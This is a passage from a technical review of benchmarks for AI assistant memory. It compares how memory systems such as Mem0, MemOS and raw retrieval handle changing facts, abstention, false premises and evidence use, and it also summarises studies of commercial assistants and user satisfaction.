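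Mem-T is a small model trained with reinforcement learning to build and search a memory that includes the raw conversation. Its 95% interval runs from 16.3% to 23.3%, and SimpleMem's from 13.9% to 20.8%, so their order is uncertain. Both are clearly ahead of plain search with text-embedding-3-small (7.0% to 11.8%). This is one of the few places where explicit memory measurably outperforms searching the raw history, although the baseline has no reranker. SimpleMem's lead is less secure than Mem-T's, because when Long's team reran several systems with the same prompt, SimpleMem's accuracy over all three question types fell from 39.0% to 26.7%, while Mem-T's rose from 40.4% to 42.1%. Mem-T may have benefited from training on LoCoMo, which MemTrace's source data may resemble.

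The drop in accuracy from early to late checkpoints does not measure forgetting alone, because the late checkpoints include facts that had not come up at the early ones, and more of the changing facts have changed by then. A system can also show a small drop because its accuracy was low to begin with, as Mem0's was on trajectory questions.

### Why a trajectory is harder than its parts

To describe how the invented user's work changed, a system must find all three sessions, put them in order, and recognise that each job replaced the one before, since someone could work at a lab and a dairy at the same time. If the system misses the April session, it will answer that the user went straight from chemistry teacher to quality manager, which is wrong even though the user held both jobs.

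The multiplication rule for multi-hop questions applies here too. Late in the history, retrieval with text-embedding-3-small answers 43.4% of current-state questions and 47.5% of earlier-state questions correctly. If the two successes were independent, it would get both states of a fact right 20.6% of the time. Long and colleagues report 20.0% for the same retriever on 426 late trajectory questions, probably those about the 213 changing facts at the last two checkpoints. The match is rough, since the two component scores also cover static facts and some facts may change more than once. But it suggests that much of the difficulty comes from needing several states at once, and that ordering them may add little. Long and colleagues themselves attribute most errors to evidence that a search could find but the system did not use.

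That 20.0% is also more than twice the 9.4% in the table, which includes MemTrace's trajectory questions about facts that never change. If the 426 questions are the ones about changing facts, the retriever's accuracy on the remaining late trajectory questions must be only about 4%.

The paper does not give the wording of these questions or their reference answers, so the reason for such a low score is unclear. Suppose someone asks the invented user's assistant how the sister's home city has changed. She has lived in York throughout, so the right answer is presumably that it has not. A model that assumes the city changed may invent a move, and one that answers only "York" may lose the mark for not saying that nothing changed. Such a question tests whether a model notices a false premise more than whether it tracks change. Roughly two-thirds of the ordinary facts are static facts or preferences,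 so MemTrace's late trajectory scores probably understate how well systems follow facts that do change.

The marking is least certain for facts that change over time. GPT-4o and a second judge, Gemini-3-Flash, disagreed about whether the answer was correct for 6 of 24 trajectory questions about changing facts and for none of the 23 about static facts.

### Tracking on MEME

The tracking questions in *MEME* (Jung, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2026) are only about facts that change. Jung's team wrote 100 histories of about 35,000 tokens each. In each history, the user updates a fact three times, and the question asks for all its values in order. The team used invented names for the values, so a model cannot guess them, and removed filler sessions that conflicted with the facts.

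Bao and colleagues ran these 100 questions with each of two answer models, so one percentage point in a model's score equals one question. In the oracle row, the model received only the evidence.

| Method | GPT-4o-mini (%) | DeepSeek-V4-Flash (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 81 | 92 |
| RAW-RAG | 78 | 87 |
| Full context | 44 | 88 |
| MemMachine | 73 | 85 |
| EMem | 63 | 87 |
| Mem0 | 61 | 57 |
| Memora | 58 | 57 |
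| EverMemOS | 50 | 71 |
| MemOS | 49 | 33 |
| MemU | 31 | 23 |

Switching the answer model from GPT-4o-mini to DeepSeek-V4-Flash doubles the full-context score, from 44% to 88%, but raises the retrieval score only from 78% to 87%. GPT-4o-mini can put the values in order when it has only the evidence, but it fails on more than half of the questions when it gets the full 35,000-token context. Retrieval with a reranker removes most of the irrelevant text, which brings GPT-4o-mini within three points of its oracle score. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, retrieval no longer scores higher than full context.

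With the stronger model, EMem, EverMemOS and MemMachine gain 12 to 24 points, which suggests that their stores keep the sequence of values and that GPT-4o-mini used it poorly. Mem0 and Memora do not improve, and MemOS and MemU get worse. Their retrieved text probably lacks some of the values or their dates, which a stronger model cannot supply.

Retrieval scores 78% or more here and under 14% late in MemTrace. The static facts and MEME's short histories, distinctive values and screened filler explain part of this gap. The retriever matters as well. Jung's team tested its own retrieval baselines with GPT-4.1-mini as the answer model and no reranker. Search with text-embedding-3-small scored 46% on tracking, and BM25 scored 16%. The team's answer prompt asked for "the value only", which may have led some models to give only the latest value.

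In the same tests, the highest score went to MD-flat, a minimal explicit memory system in which the language model keeps all its notes in a single text file that it can read, rewrite and add to. It scored 77%, against 69% for full context and 43% for Mem0. It answered only eight more questions correctly than full context, but 31 more than text-embedding-3-small. Answering a tracking question requires the whole sequence of updates, and a file that grows by one line with each update keeps that sequence in one place.

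MD-flat's accuracy on tracking questions depended on which model wrote the notes, and a stronger model lowered it. On 20 of the histories, with Claude Sonnet 4 answering, tracking accuracy was 70% with notes by GPT-4.1-mini and 20% with notes by Claude Opus 4.7. Opus was much better at keeping the file up to date. When one change affected another fact, it often rewrote the second fact in place, and accuracy on questions about facts the user had asked to delete rose from 20% to 80%. The most likely explanation for the drop in tracking is that Opus also replaced old values that tracking questions ask for. With 20 questions per score, the exact figures are imprecise, but a difference of ten questions is unlikely to be due to chance.

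### A second check, and the order of events

*MemOps* tests trajectories in another way. The user tells the assistant things, corrects some and asks it to forget others, with about four such events in a history of about 61,000 tokens. The question asks for the intermediate states as well as the final one. The scores are consistent with a set of 82 questions.

| Method | Accuracy on trajectory questions (%) |
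|---|---|
| Evidence alone, seven models | 74.4–92.7 |
| Full context, same seven models | 20.7–59.8 |
| BM25, whole sessions, GPT-4.1-mini | 54.9 |
| BM25, single turns, GPT-4.1-mini | 7.3 |
| MemOS | 43.9 |
| Mem0 | 8.5 |

All seven models can follow a trajectory when given the evidence directly, but they lose much of that ability in the longer history. Gemini-3-Flash falls furthest, from 80.5% to 20.7%. With the same search and answer model, retrieving whole sessions scores 47.6 points higher than retrieving single turns. A correction such as "no, make that the 14th" makes little sense without the turns around it. *MemOps* also attributes Mem0's low score to missing context, since Mem0 returns short extracted facts that often lose the order of events. The benchmark's developers work at the company behind MemOS, so their comparison of MemOS with Mem0 deserves some caution, but the retrieval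 result does not depend on either product.

BEAM has questions about the order in which events came up, and its scoring separates remembering events from ordering them. The judge first matches the events in the reply to those in the reference, which gives an F1. The order score is Kendall's τ, which compares every pair of matched events. With *C* pairs in the right order and *D* in the wrong order, and ignoring ties,

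τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

Score = F1 × (τ + 1) / 2

A reply that lists all three of the invented user's jobs but swaps the last two has two pairs in the right order and one in the wrong order, so τ is 1/3 and the score is 0.67. A reply that leaves out the brewery but orders the other two jobs correctly has an F1 of 0.8 and scores 0.80. Leaving out an event therefore lowers the score less than misplacing one, whereas a grader who marked trajectory questions only right or wrong would probably fail both replies.

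On the ordering questions in BEAM-100K, with Qwen3-30B-A3B as the answer model, Zhou and colleagues found that the best raw retrieval method scored 36.0% and the best explicit memory system, LightMem, scored 37.0%. On 40 questions that is a tie. When they supplied the evidence directly, the raw turns scored 71.3%, A-Mem 76.6%, LightMem 57.6% and Mem0 33.9%. Raw history therefore loses about half of its possible ordering score in search, and several of the stores that rewrite the conversation lose much of the order before search begins.

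All of these facts change on a particular day, but opinions and moods shift gradually. *CloneMem* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests such changes using invented diaries, posts and messages that span one to three years. With GPT-4o-mini and ten retrieved items, a plain search found 27.5% of the needed items, A-Mem 26.9% and Mem0 17.5%. These figures pool eight kinds of question, some of which ask for a single fact, but they provide no evidence that summarising a life in advance makes its gradual changes easier to find.

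### Facts the user never mentioned

An assistant should say that it doesn't know what the brewery paid. In tests with a 1,000-token budget, abstention questions were the only type on which explicit memory beat raw retrieval on both of Zhou's benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Questions | Best raw retrieval (%) | Best explicit memory (%) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongMemEval-S | 30 | 70.0 | SimpleMem, 76.7 | +6.7 |
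| BEAM-100K | 40 | 61.2 | HyperMem, 76.2 | +15.0 |

The gain is two questions on LongMemEval-S and about six on BEAM-100K, where it comes from a different system. As with the other question types in Zhou's breakdown, explicit memory also had more chances to score well by luck.

Zhou's oracle condition suggests how the gain arises. Abstention questions have no supporting evidence, so the answer model received no passages, and it correctly declined to answer all 40 BEAM questions. Its failures in the ordinary test therefore came from passages that seemed to contain an answer. For example, a search for the brewery's pay would return the April session about the new job, and a model given that text may try to produce a figure.

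A store that loses details would return less of the text that tempts a model to answer when it should abstain. HyperMem, which scored highest on BEAM abstention, also lost the most stated details in Zhou's oracle test, so its gain on abstention may partly come from weak memory. One LoCoMo study left out the adversarial questions because of the same problem.

MemTrace shows no such gain for explicit memory. With the same answer model, Mem0 declined 99.3% of questions about unmentioned facts, A-Mem declined 97.4%, and plain BM25 search declined 96.4%.

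### Questions that get a fact wrong

If the invented user asks "Did I enjoy teaching physics in Leeds?", the assistant should reply that the subject was chemistry. This requires more than declining to answer, because the system must find the true fact and contradict the user. Long's team judged separately whether each reply corrected the premise, declined to answer, or invented something, so the rates do not always add up to 100%.

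| System | Unmentioned fact, correct (%) | False premise, corrected (%) | False premise, declined (%) | False premise, invented (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 99.3 | 14.6 | 82.5 | 2.7 |
| A-Mem | 97.4 | 20.1 | 78.3 | 1.1 |
| REMem | 94.5 | 35.1 | 61.8 | 4.9 |
| BM25 | 96.6 | 76.7 | 20.3 | 3.6 |
| SimpleMem | 91.6 | 74.0 | 13.9 | 12.6 |
| HippoRAG-v2 | 94.4 | 80.2 | 11.7 | 11.1 |
| Full context, Gemini-3-Flash | 96.0 | 79.8 | 15.2 | 6.4 |
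| Full context, Qwen3.5-35B | 89.6 | 88.6 | 8.4 | 3.9 |

Mem0 has the best score on unmentioned facts and the worst on false premises because it declines nearly every question that doesn't match its stored memories. It would rank first on a benchmark with only abstention questions. If users asked the two kinds of question equally often, Mem0 would handle about 57% of them correctly and BM25 about 87%.

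When a system fails to correct a false premise, it has usually stored the relevant fact. In a check of 40 false-premise questions about one user, Mem0's top three results included a highly relevant fact for 32. When Long's team kept Mem0's memory unchanged but replaced GPT-4o-mini with Gemini-3-Flash as the answer model, its correction rate rose from 14.6% to 59.8%. REMem's rose from 35.1% to 60.1%, but HippoRAG-v2's fell from 80.2% to 69.9%. GPT-4o-mini seems to treat a short fact that contradicts the question as a failure to find an answer, and to use longer raw passages more confidently.

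The prompt has a similar effect. When Long's team reran HippoRAG-v2 with the common prompt, it declined 96.5% of questions about unmentioned facts, up from 57.5%, but corrected 33.8% of false premises, down from 80.2%. A prompt that makes the model more cautious raises the abstention score and lowers the false-premise score, so a system's abstention score is hard to interpret without its false-premise score from the same run.

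### Facts that stop being true

A fact can also become unknown after the user has stated it. Suppose the invented user had said in April that the walk to the brewery took ten minutes. After the move to the dairy in Hull, the old answer is wrong and no new one exists, so the assistant should say that it is now uncertain how long the walk takes. Jung's team calls this type of question Absence.

Six memory systems averaged 2% on it with GPT-4.1-mini. The score is so low partly because a system gets credit only if it also answered correctly before the change. A system that never stored the ten-minute walk therefore gets no credit for saying it is unsure, as it could on ordinary abstention questions.

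The answer model accounts for much of the difficulty. In Bao's oracle condition, DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 91.5% of Absence questions correctly and GPT-4o-mini 36.2%. With the full context, DeepSeek answered 23.9% correctly, and no memory system did better than 20.0%. These figures are slightly off because Bao's counts imply 130 Absence questions, ten of which Jung's team has since withdrawn because their sessions do state a new value.

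## Tracing where wrong answers come from

On MEME's Absence questions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash did far better with the evidence alone than with any memory system. The model could usually work out the right reply, so something went wrong before it answered, and an accuracy score cannot show what. Suppose the invented user asks "What subject did I teach?" and gets a wrong reply. There are three places where the system could have lost the answer:

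- **Writing.** The store says that the user once worked at a school in Leeds, but not that the subject was chemistry.
- **Retrieval.** The store contains the chemistry, but the search returns other entries.
- **Use.** The text given to the answer model mentions chemistry, and the model still gets it wrong.

Researchers separate these by asking the same questions with the same answer model and changing only the text it receives. Write *A*(evidence) for its accuracy on the original evidence alone, *A*(store) for its accuracy when it receives the whole store or the right entries from it, and *A*(retrieved) for its accuracy on what the system's own search returns. Then

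Use loss = 100 − *A*(evidence)

Write loss = *A*(evidence) − *A*(store)

Retrieval loss = *A*(store) − *A*(retrieved)

The three losses add up to the system's total shortfall, but each one shows only where the score drops. If the search returns the passage about chemistry along with nine irrelevant ones and the model overlooks it, the error counts as a retrieval loss, because the model would have answered correctly with the evidence alone.

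### Failing with the evidence in hand

In LongMemEval's original tests, GPT-4o missed 13% of questions even when it received only the evidence sessions, and the other four models missed between 26% and 34%. Wu and colleagues concluded that using retrieved text is hard even when the search is perfect. Asking for notes on each session had helped GPT-4o, and it also raised Llama 3.1 70B from 74.4% to 84.8%. It made no difference for Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 71.0% both ways, and slightly hurt the smallest model. Even with perfect recall, notes and a structured layout together raised accuracy by up to 10 points across three models.

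The use loss depends heavily on the answer model. When Bao and colleagues gave three models the evidence for MEME's questions, GPT-4o-mini averaged 50.5% over the six tasks, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B 70.3% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 85.5%. The gap was widest on cascade questions, where a rule the user stated earlier means that a change in one fact also changes another. For example, the invented user might have said in April that a job in Hull would mean commuting by train. If the user has a job there from September, the right answer from then on is the train. GPT-4o-mini got 1.8% of these questions right, Qwen 39.6% and DeepSeek 82.3%. A study that uses GPT-4o-mini as its answer model will therefore find many use failures that a stronger model would not make.

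### Stores with a fixed size

In *WhenLoss* (May 2026), Yu, Lin and Wu measured write and retrieval losses directly. They ran all 500 LongMemEval questions on histories of about 121,000 tokens and averaged the results of GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each memory system had to fit its store into 5,000 tokens, about 4% of the history, which was small enough for them to put the whole store in the answer model's prompt.

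The three models averaged 53% when given only the evidence. The score is low partly because a reply counted as correct only if it contained the reference answer word for word. The models lost 47 points at this stage, more than any system lost in writing or retrieval. That loss combines real failures to use the evidence with the effect of strict marking, and *WhenLoss* leaves it out of its diagnosis.

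Four of the six existing designs that the team tested clearly lost more in writing than in retrieval. The team's own method, Expected Predictive Compression (EPC), was the only design to lose more in retrieval. For each session, EPC has a language model guess five questions that the user might later ask about it and keep the evidence for them. The team then repeated the test for EPC and three of the other designs with stores of different sizes. The table gives the losses for EPC and two of those three designs, in percentage points.

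| Store size (tokens) | Raw passages, write loss | Raw passages, retrieval loss | Summaries, write loss | Summaries, retrieval loss | EPC, write loss | EPC, retrieval loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 40 | 3 | 21 | 5 | 10 | 8 |
| 5,000 | 31 | 4 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 7 |
| 10,000 | 22 | 6 | 4 | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| 20,000 | 17 | 6 | 2 | 8 | 1 | 7 |

The same summary method loses more in writing when the store holds 5,000 tokens and more in retrieval when it holds 10,000, so Yu and colleagues advise developers to run the test at the store size they plan to use.

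So many raw passages are lost at the writing step because the store drops the oldest ones when it is full. At 5,000 tokens, it keeps only the most recent 25. Other studies of raw-history retrieval index the whole history and lose nothing at this step. These figures describe an assistant with a hard storage limit, so they are not evidence against retrieval over the whole history.

The team checked the method by damaging the summary system. Deleting a random quarter or half of the stored entries widened the write gap, and replacing the top search results with low-ranked ones widened the retrieval gap. A count that involves no answer model is consistent with these results. Of the names, dates and numbers in the reference answers, 70% survived in EPC's store and 55% in the summaries. The team notes that the write loss is still an upper bound, because a model may also do worse with the format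 of a stored note than with the original conversation.

### Supplying the right entries from a larger store

Most memory systems don't limit the size of their stores. When a store is too large to give to the model whole, researchers have to pick out the right entries. Zhou and colleagues did this on BEAM-100K by giving Qwen3-30B-A3B only the entries made from each question's evidence. Over all ten question types, the model scored 77.7% with the original turns, 79.5% with MemoryBank's entries and 78.8% with A-Mem's. It scored much lower with entries from the other four systems, at 68.5% for LightMem, 62.1% for SimpleMem, 59.1% for Mem0 and 55.0% for HyperMem. Better search alone could not close those gaps, because the model already had every entry made from the evidence.

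MemoryBank and A-Mem, which keep the original wording, lost almost nothing when writing entries to memory. Their best scores with a real search were 21 to 22 points lower than their scores when the model was given the right entries. Even with the right entries, the model missed 20 to 21 points, so the losses from retrieval and use were about equal. The true retrieval loss is probably larger, because each best score is the highest of 64 combinations of search method and context budget, chosen after the results were in. An index of all the raw turns had a similar retrieval loss.

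A memory store that holds less can also do better. With the right entries supplied, an index of only the user's turns scored 73.3%, 4.4 points below an index of all turns, but its best score with a real search was higher than the full index's. Leaving out the assistant's long replies loses some answers but probably makes the rest easier to find.

The gaps for the four weaker systems somewhat overstate their write losses. HyperMem's entries can be traced only to a whole session and SimpleMem's only to a window of 20 turns, so the model also received irrelevant entries. Mem0 built its store with a language model that suited it poorly.

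Bao and colleagues ran a similar test on MEME with GPT-4o-mini. A program searched each system's complete store for entries containing the reference answer or related names and gave the model the best ones, up to 5,000 tokens. For comparison, the model answered from the original evidence sessions, chosen in the same way, and scored 61.6%.

| System | Its own search (%) | Best entries from the complete store (%) | Gain | Shortfall from original evidence |
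|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAW-RAG | 39.3 | 57.5 | +18.2 | 4.1 |
| MemMachine | 37.1 | 57.5 | +20.4 | 4.1 |
| EverMemOS | 21.6 | 51.6 | +30.0 | 10.0 |
| EMem | 33.8 | 48.4 | +14.5 | 13.2 |
| MemOS | 30.2 | 45.1 | +14.9 | 16.5 |
| Mem0 | 27.8 | 32.3 | +4.5 | 29.3 |
| MemU | 19.9 | 31.1 | +11.2 | 30.5 |

The last column is the better guide to write loss. RAW-RAG stores the whole conversation, so its write loss should be zero, and its 4.1-point shortfall shows how many points are lost to the procedure itself. MemMachine, which also keeps the conversation, has the same shortfall. Mem0 and MemU fall about 30 points short, so most of their loss occurs before any search. Removing the 5,000-token limit did not help, as the shortfalls then ranged from 7.6 to 29.4 points. RAW-RAG's grew to 7.8, probably because the model had to read much more text.

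Mem0's shortfall may be overstated. The team exported its store after the last session, when Mem0 had already overwritten some old values. Three of the six tasks give credit only if the system also answered correctly before the value changed, and the right answer at that point may have been one of the overwritten values.

The gain column is harder to interpret because the complete-store test also changed the prompt, adding the question type and instructions for handling it. For example, the model was instructed to say that the user had removed a fact, without revealing the fact. Given the original evidence, GPT-4o-mini scored 39% on deletion questions under the ordinary procedure and 92% under the new one. Part of EverMemOS's 30-point gain therefore probably came from the instructions, and the rest from entries its search had missed.

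### Two studies that blame opposite steps

Long and colleagues and Bao's team both asked which step causes most wrong answers, and reached opposite conclusions. Long's team took 300 MemTrace questions and ran a simple search with text-embedding-3-small. The search reached the session containing the evidence for 279 of them. The team then looked up whether the retrieval baseline with the same embedding model had answered correctly in the main experiment:

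- for 21 questions, the search did not reach the session
- for 220, it reached the session and the baseline's answer was wrong
- for 59, it reached the session and the baseline's answer was right

Wrong answers with the relevant session in reach were about ten times as common as questions whose session was missed. All 13 systems showed this pattern, getting between 69.2% (HippoRAG-v2) and 88.2% (MIRIX, which divides memory work among several agents) of the 279 reachable questions wrong.

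The team then gave GPT-4o-mini the evidence for each system's reachable failures, and it answered 80.4% to 83.9% of those questions correctly. It did equally well on 120 hard questions, including 40 trajectory questions that all 13 systems had failed. It got 85% of those 40 right, while GPT-4.1-mini got 70%. Long and colleagues conclude that the systems are limited mainly by how they use evidence, and that more storage or better retrieval would help less.

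Bao and colleagues checked whether the search results contained enough evidence to answer each question. They call the share of questions with sufficient evidence *coverage*, and the accuracy on those questions *utilization*. On MemoryAgentBench, a language model judged whether the evidence was sufficient. On MEME, a program checked for everything each type of question needs, such as all the values for a list question, or the values and their order for a tracking question.

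| System | MemoryAgentBench, coverage (%) | MemoryAgentBench, utilization (%) | MEME, coverage (%) | MEME, utilization (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAW-RAG | 45.3 | 84.4 | 76.3 | 73.8 |
| Mem0 | 40.0 | 82.4 | 63.2 | 65.5 |
| EMem | 34.7 | 89.7 | 50.1 | 86.6 |
| MemOS | 34.5 | 85.9 | 62.1 | 66.7 |
| EverMemOS | 25.1 | 80.0 | 47.6 | 76.9 |
| MemMachine | 21.5 | 84.3 | 70.4 | 82.7 |
| MemU | 19.1 | 89.4 | 35.7 | 84.2 |

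On MemoryAgentBench, sufficient evidence reached the answer model for 19% to 45% of questions (coverage), and when it did, the model answered correctly 80% to 90% of the time (utilization). Coverage also varies more between systems than utilization does, so Bao and colleagues call access to evidence a major bottleneck. For RAW-RAG, 1,133 of the 2,071 questions lacked sufficient evidence, nearly eight times the 146 that had it and were still answered wrongly. MemTrace found the opposite pattern, with failures to use evidence outnumbering failures to access it ten to one.

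The coverage figures for MemoryAgentBench are probably too low. Some of its tasks ask for a label learned from examples or a summary of a whole novel, and a few retrieved passages would seldom count as sufficient for those. The judge also saw at most 9,000 characters, drawn from around the reference answer or, if the answer did not appear word for word, from the start of the text. This could lower MemMachine's coverage, since it supplied about 26,000 tokens per question, far more than the judge could see. Its coverage was second lowest on MemoryAgentBench but second highest on MEME, where the program did not depend on an excerpt.

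The split is much more even on MEME, where RAW-RAG lacked sufficient evidence for 281 of the 1,188 questions and answered another 238 wrongly despite having it. The eight-to-one ratio is therefore specific to one benchmark, even within Bao's study.

### The same wrong answer under both definitions

Much of the disagreement comes from teams defining "having the evidence" differently. Suppose the invented user asks, "How has my work changed this year?" and a memory system replies, "You went from teaching chemistry to managing quality at a dairy." The answer leaves out the brewery job from April.

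MemTrace checks whether a simple search can find the session that the benchmark marks as the source of the answer. Suppose this is the September session, where the latest change took place. If the search finds that session but the reply is wrong, MemTrace counts the case as a failure of use.

Under Bao and colleagues' criterion, the same case counts as a failure of access, because the retrieved text must contain all three jobs and their order, and the brewery is missing.

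MemTrace's test is also weaker because it used one search to decide which questions were reachable and applied the result to every system. The total is therefore 279 for all 13 systems, including the three models that read the full context and did no searching. Mem0 has 234 reachable failures, but the test did not check whether Mem0 had stored the facts or whether its own search had returned them. Some of these failures are probably write losses.

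The label for the missing brewery job therefore depends on both the test and what went wrong. In every row of this table, the simple search found the marked session.

| What happened to the brewery job | MemTrace's label | Bao's coverage label | Label from the store tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system never stored it | Use | Access | Writing |
| The system stored it, but the search did not return it | Use | Access | Retrieval |
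| The search returned the April session's packing list, but not the line about the job | Use | Access | Retrieval |
| The search returned all three jobs, but the model left one out | Use | Use | Retrieval, or use if the model also fails on the evidence alone |

The two studies agree only in the last row. Long and colleagues acknowledge much of this, calling reaching the right session "only a weak precondition" and describing the harder step as selecting and presenting evidence in a form the model can use. Bao and colleagues would count a failure to select evidence as a failure of access.

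MemTrace tested a text-embedding-3-small baseline whose search is close to the one in the test. Once GPT-4o-mini had the evidence, it correctly answered 178 (80.9%) of that baseline's 220 reachable failures. The other 42 are clear failures to use the evidence, except any with a faulty reference answer or grade. For the 178, the retrieved text may have lacked part of the evidence, or it may have contained all of it and the model overlooked it among other passages. The experiment cannot distinguish these two causes, so it doesn't establish that failure to use the evidence is the main problem.

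The 300 questions also seem harder than average. The baseline got only 59 (19.7%) right, compared with an average of 33.4% on the full benchmark even at the last two checkpoints. Long and colleagues say that the size of the ten-to-one ratio depends on the retriever and that only its direction should be trusted, but the direction also depends on the definition.

On some MemTrace questions, though, the answer model does fail to use stored facts. For example, GPT-4o-mini failed to correct false premises using the facts Mem0 had stored. In a test on three users, showing the model how similar each stored fact was to the question raised its correction rate from 13.3% to 26.3%. With Gemini-3-Flash as the answer model, showing the similarity scores led to more invented answers on false premises and fewer refusals on questions about unmentioned facts.

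### What a shared definition would need

A shared definition of when evidence is present would have to start from the facts a question needs. For the question about the user's work, these are the three jobs and their order. A benchmark would list these facts for each question and count the evidence as present only if all of them appear in the text. MEME's checks come closest, since they already require the order of a tracking question's values and the rule behind a cascade. A session label is enough only when the answer model receives the whole session and the question needs no other session.

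The test would have to examine both the system's memory store and the text its search returned. If a needed fact is missing from the store, the failure occurred when the system wrote to memory. If the fact is in the store but not in the returned text, the failure occurred during retrieval. A separate search, such as MemTrace's, shows only how hard the evidence is to find.

When a model receives all the facts and still answers wrongly, the cause may be its reasoning or the irrelevant text around the evidence. Giving it the evidence alone, with the same prompt, would separate the two. When facts are missing, it would also help to add only those facts to the retrieved text and leave the other passages in place. MemTrace's and Bao's evidence tests replaced the retrieved text altogether, which supplied the missing evidence and removed the distractions at the same time.

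Researchers would have to use the same answer model and grading method before comparing the share of wrong answers that studies attribute to each cause. Given the same MEME evidence, GPT-4o-mini has a use loss of 49.5 points and DeepSeek-V4-Flash has one of 14.5. A memory system could therefore appear limited by use in one study and by access in another, even if both studies applied the same definition and the system stored and retrieved the same text.

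## Studies of commercial assistants, real conversations and tasks beyond question answering

Researchers need access to the memory store to tell whether an error came from writing a memory or retrieving it. Most people use memory through a consumer product such as ChatGPT, where outsiders can see only part of the store and none of the retrieval process. Researchers can still test whether such a product answers correctly, whether people prefer it, and whether memory helps with tasks other than answering questions about the past.

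### Commercial assistants

In August 2024, Wu and colleagues ran a pilot of LongMemEval on ChatGPT and Coze, two products that then kept a list of facts about each user. For each of 97 questions, they built a history of three to six sessions, about a tenth as long as those in LongMemEval-S. Annotators typed every conversation into the product turn by turn, then asked the question in a new session.

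| System | Model | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full context | GPT-4o | 91.8 |
| ChatGPT | GPT-4o-mini | 71.1 |
| ChatGPT | GPT-4o | 57.7 |
| Coze | GPT-4o | 33.0 |
| Coze | GPT-3.5-turbo | 24.7 |

GPT-4o could answer nearly all the questions from the text, so most of the 34-point loss in ChatGPT came from its memory. Wu and colleagues found that ChatGPT tended to overwrite important facts as the chats went on, and that Coze often failed to record facts the user had mentioned indirectly. Both are losses in writing to memory. ChatGPT answered 13 more questions correctly with GPT-4o-mini than with GPT-4o, perhaps because the smaller model overwrote less.

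These scores describe software from 2024. Many current assistants also draw on the text of past chats, which would avoid some of these losses. The most thorough recent test of these products, *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026), audits their privacy and does not measure whether their answers are right. In June and July 2026, the researchers held about 3,800 sessions with ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika as two invented users, whose personal details were too unusual for a model to guess. They then asked for the details with different memory settings switched on, and again after deleting everything.

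The memory that users could inspect showed about 20% less, on average, than the assistants had stored. Deletion removed most details, but all five assistants still disclosed some afterwards, including health details. This is a privacy problem, and it also makes benchmarking harder, because a tester who clears an account between histories can't be sure that the next run starts empty. Turning memory off may not give a true no-memory baseline either.

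The assistants also save things without being asked. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), a study of ChatGPT's memory, gives an example in which ChatGPT saved the remark "I prefer work life balance" without any request. Jarin and colleagues found that pasted text containing words such as "remember" increased the storage of personal details, by 25% in Copilot and 15% in Claude. LongMemEval rewards systems for picking up facts that users mention in passing, but many users would object if an assistant saved a diagnosis from a forwarded email.

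### What people think of assistants with memory

In *Beyond Goldfish Memory* (2021), crowdworkers each played one of two characters in the fifth session of a conversation, after reading a summary of the first four. They exchanged 15 messages with a model and rated it out of five for how engaging it was.

| Model | What it could use | Rating | Replies that mention the partner's earlier topics (%) |
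|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot, an existing chatbot | 128 tokens | 3.14 | 14.5 |
| Same model, trained on multi-session chats | 128 tokens | 3.29 | 21.8 |
| Same training | 1,024 tokens | 3.47 | 22.5 |
| Same training, with searchable summaries (best of three versions) | Summaries of earlier sessions | 3.68 | 26.4 |

The models with summaries scored significantly higher than BlenderBot, but they differ from it in training as well as memory. The second row is a fairer baseline, and the gain over it is about 0.4 points. The gain over the model with 1,024 tokens of dialogue is about 0.2 points, based on roughly 80 conversations per model, and the paper doesn't report whether that gain is significant.

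Perplexity results from the same study suggest that memory matters most at the start of a session, when people greet each other again and refer to the past much more than they do later. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the words people wrote, so lower is better. In the fifth session, human-written summaries of the earlier sessions lowered perplexity from 10.46 to 7.77 on the opening message, but only from 9.30 to 8.96 over all messages.

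*Keep Me Updated! Memory Management in Long-term Conversations* (2022) compares three models over five live sessions. One had no memory, one only added to its memory, and one also removed or replaced old entries. The model with no memory scored below average on four of five measures. The model that updated its memory scored higher than the one that only added to it on how well it seemed to remember, and its lead grew in the last two sessions. Bao and colleagues found the opposite for Mem0 on LoCoMo, which does not test changed facts, whereas a person in a live chat notices when the model brings up an outdated fact.

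Those models are far weaker than current ones. The best recent evidence comes from *MemUse*, a four-month study in which 40 people kept a diary with an assistant running on GPT-4.1-mini. The software randomly assigned each session one of seven kinds of memory. The simplest was a summary of past conversations, and the others added retrieved messages or up to the whole history. Scores on question-answering benchmarks ranged from 19.7% with the summary alone to 70.1% with the whole history, but satisfaction differed little between conditions. After the team excluded 11 people, mostly because they gave almost the same rating every time, satisfaction in every condition was within 0.06 standard deviations of satisfaction with the summary alone.

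This shows that a 50-point gain in recall can go unnoticed, but not that memory is useless to users, because all seven conditions included the summary and none had memory switched off. One reason the gain went unnoticed is that people seldom called on memory. The team found only 147 moments in which either side clearly referred to an earlier session, about one for every 73 user messages. LoCoMo, by comparison, has about one question for every four user messages.

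An assistant can also recall a fact when asked but fail to use it in conversation. The team took 72 moments when users had referred to the past unprompted, such as a plan to listen to the music that the assistant had recommended "the other day". With the whole history in its prompt, GPT-4.1-mini answered 78.8% of direct questions about the facts behind these moments, but only 22.2% of its ordinary replies showed that it remembered the topic. With Mem0, only 41.5% of the direct questions were answered, but 58.3% of replies showed memory. Letta's agent scored 61.4% on the questions and 56.9% on the replies. Both explicit memory systems therefore beat full context by over 30 points on ordinary replies, while a recall benchmark would have ranked full context above them. Short notes probably help the model notice the relevant fact when the user does not ask for it directly.

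In the 48 of these sessions with usable ratings, user satisfaction was 0.56 standard deviations higher when the reply showed memory (95% interval 0.12 to 0.98). This link is observational and comes from 16 people. Unprompted recall was not linked to higher satisfaction. In the eight rated cases where the assistant brought up the past at a bad moment, satisfaction was about half a standard deviation below the user's average.

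In interviews for *Biased or Personalized?* (2026), 20 people who had used ChatGPT to build software gave a similarly mixed account of its memory. They mostly found the entries accurate, though some were out of date or came from one-off chats. They liked personalisation when it saved effort, but some of those planning a project had no use for it because they already knew what they wanted.

### Messages written by people

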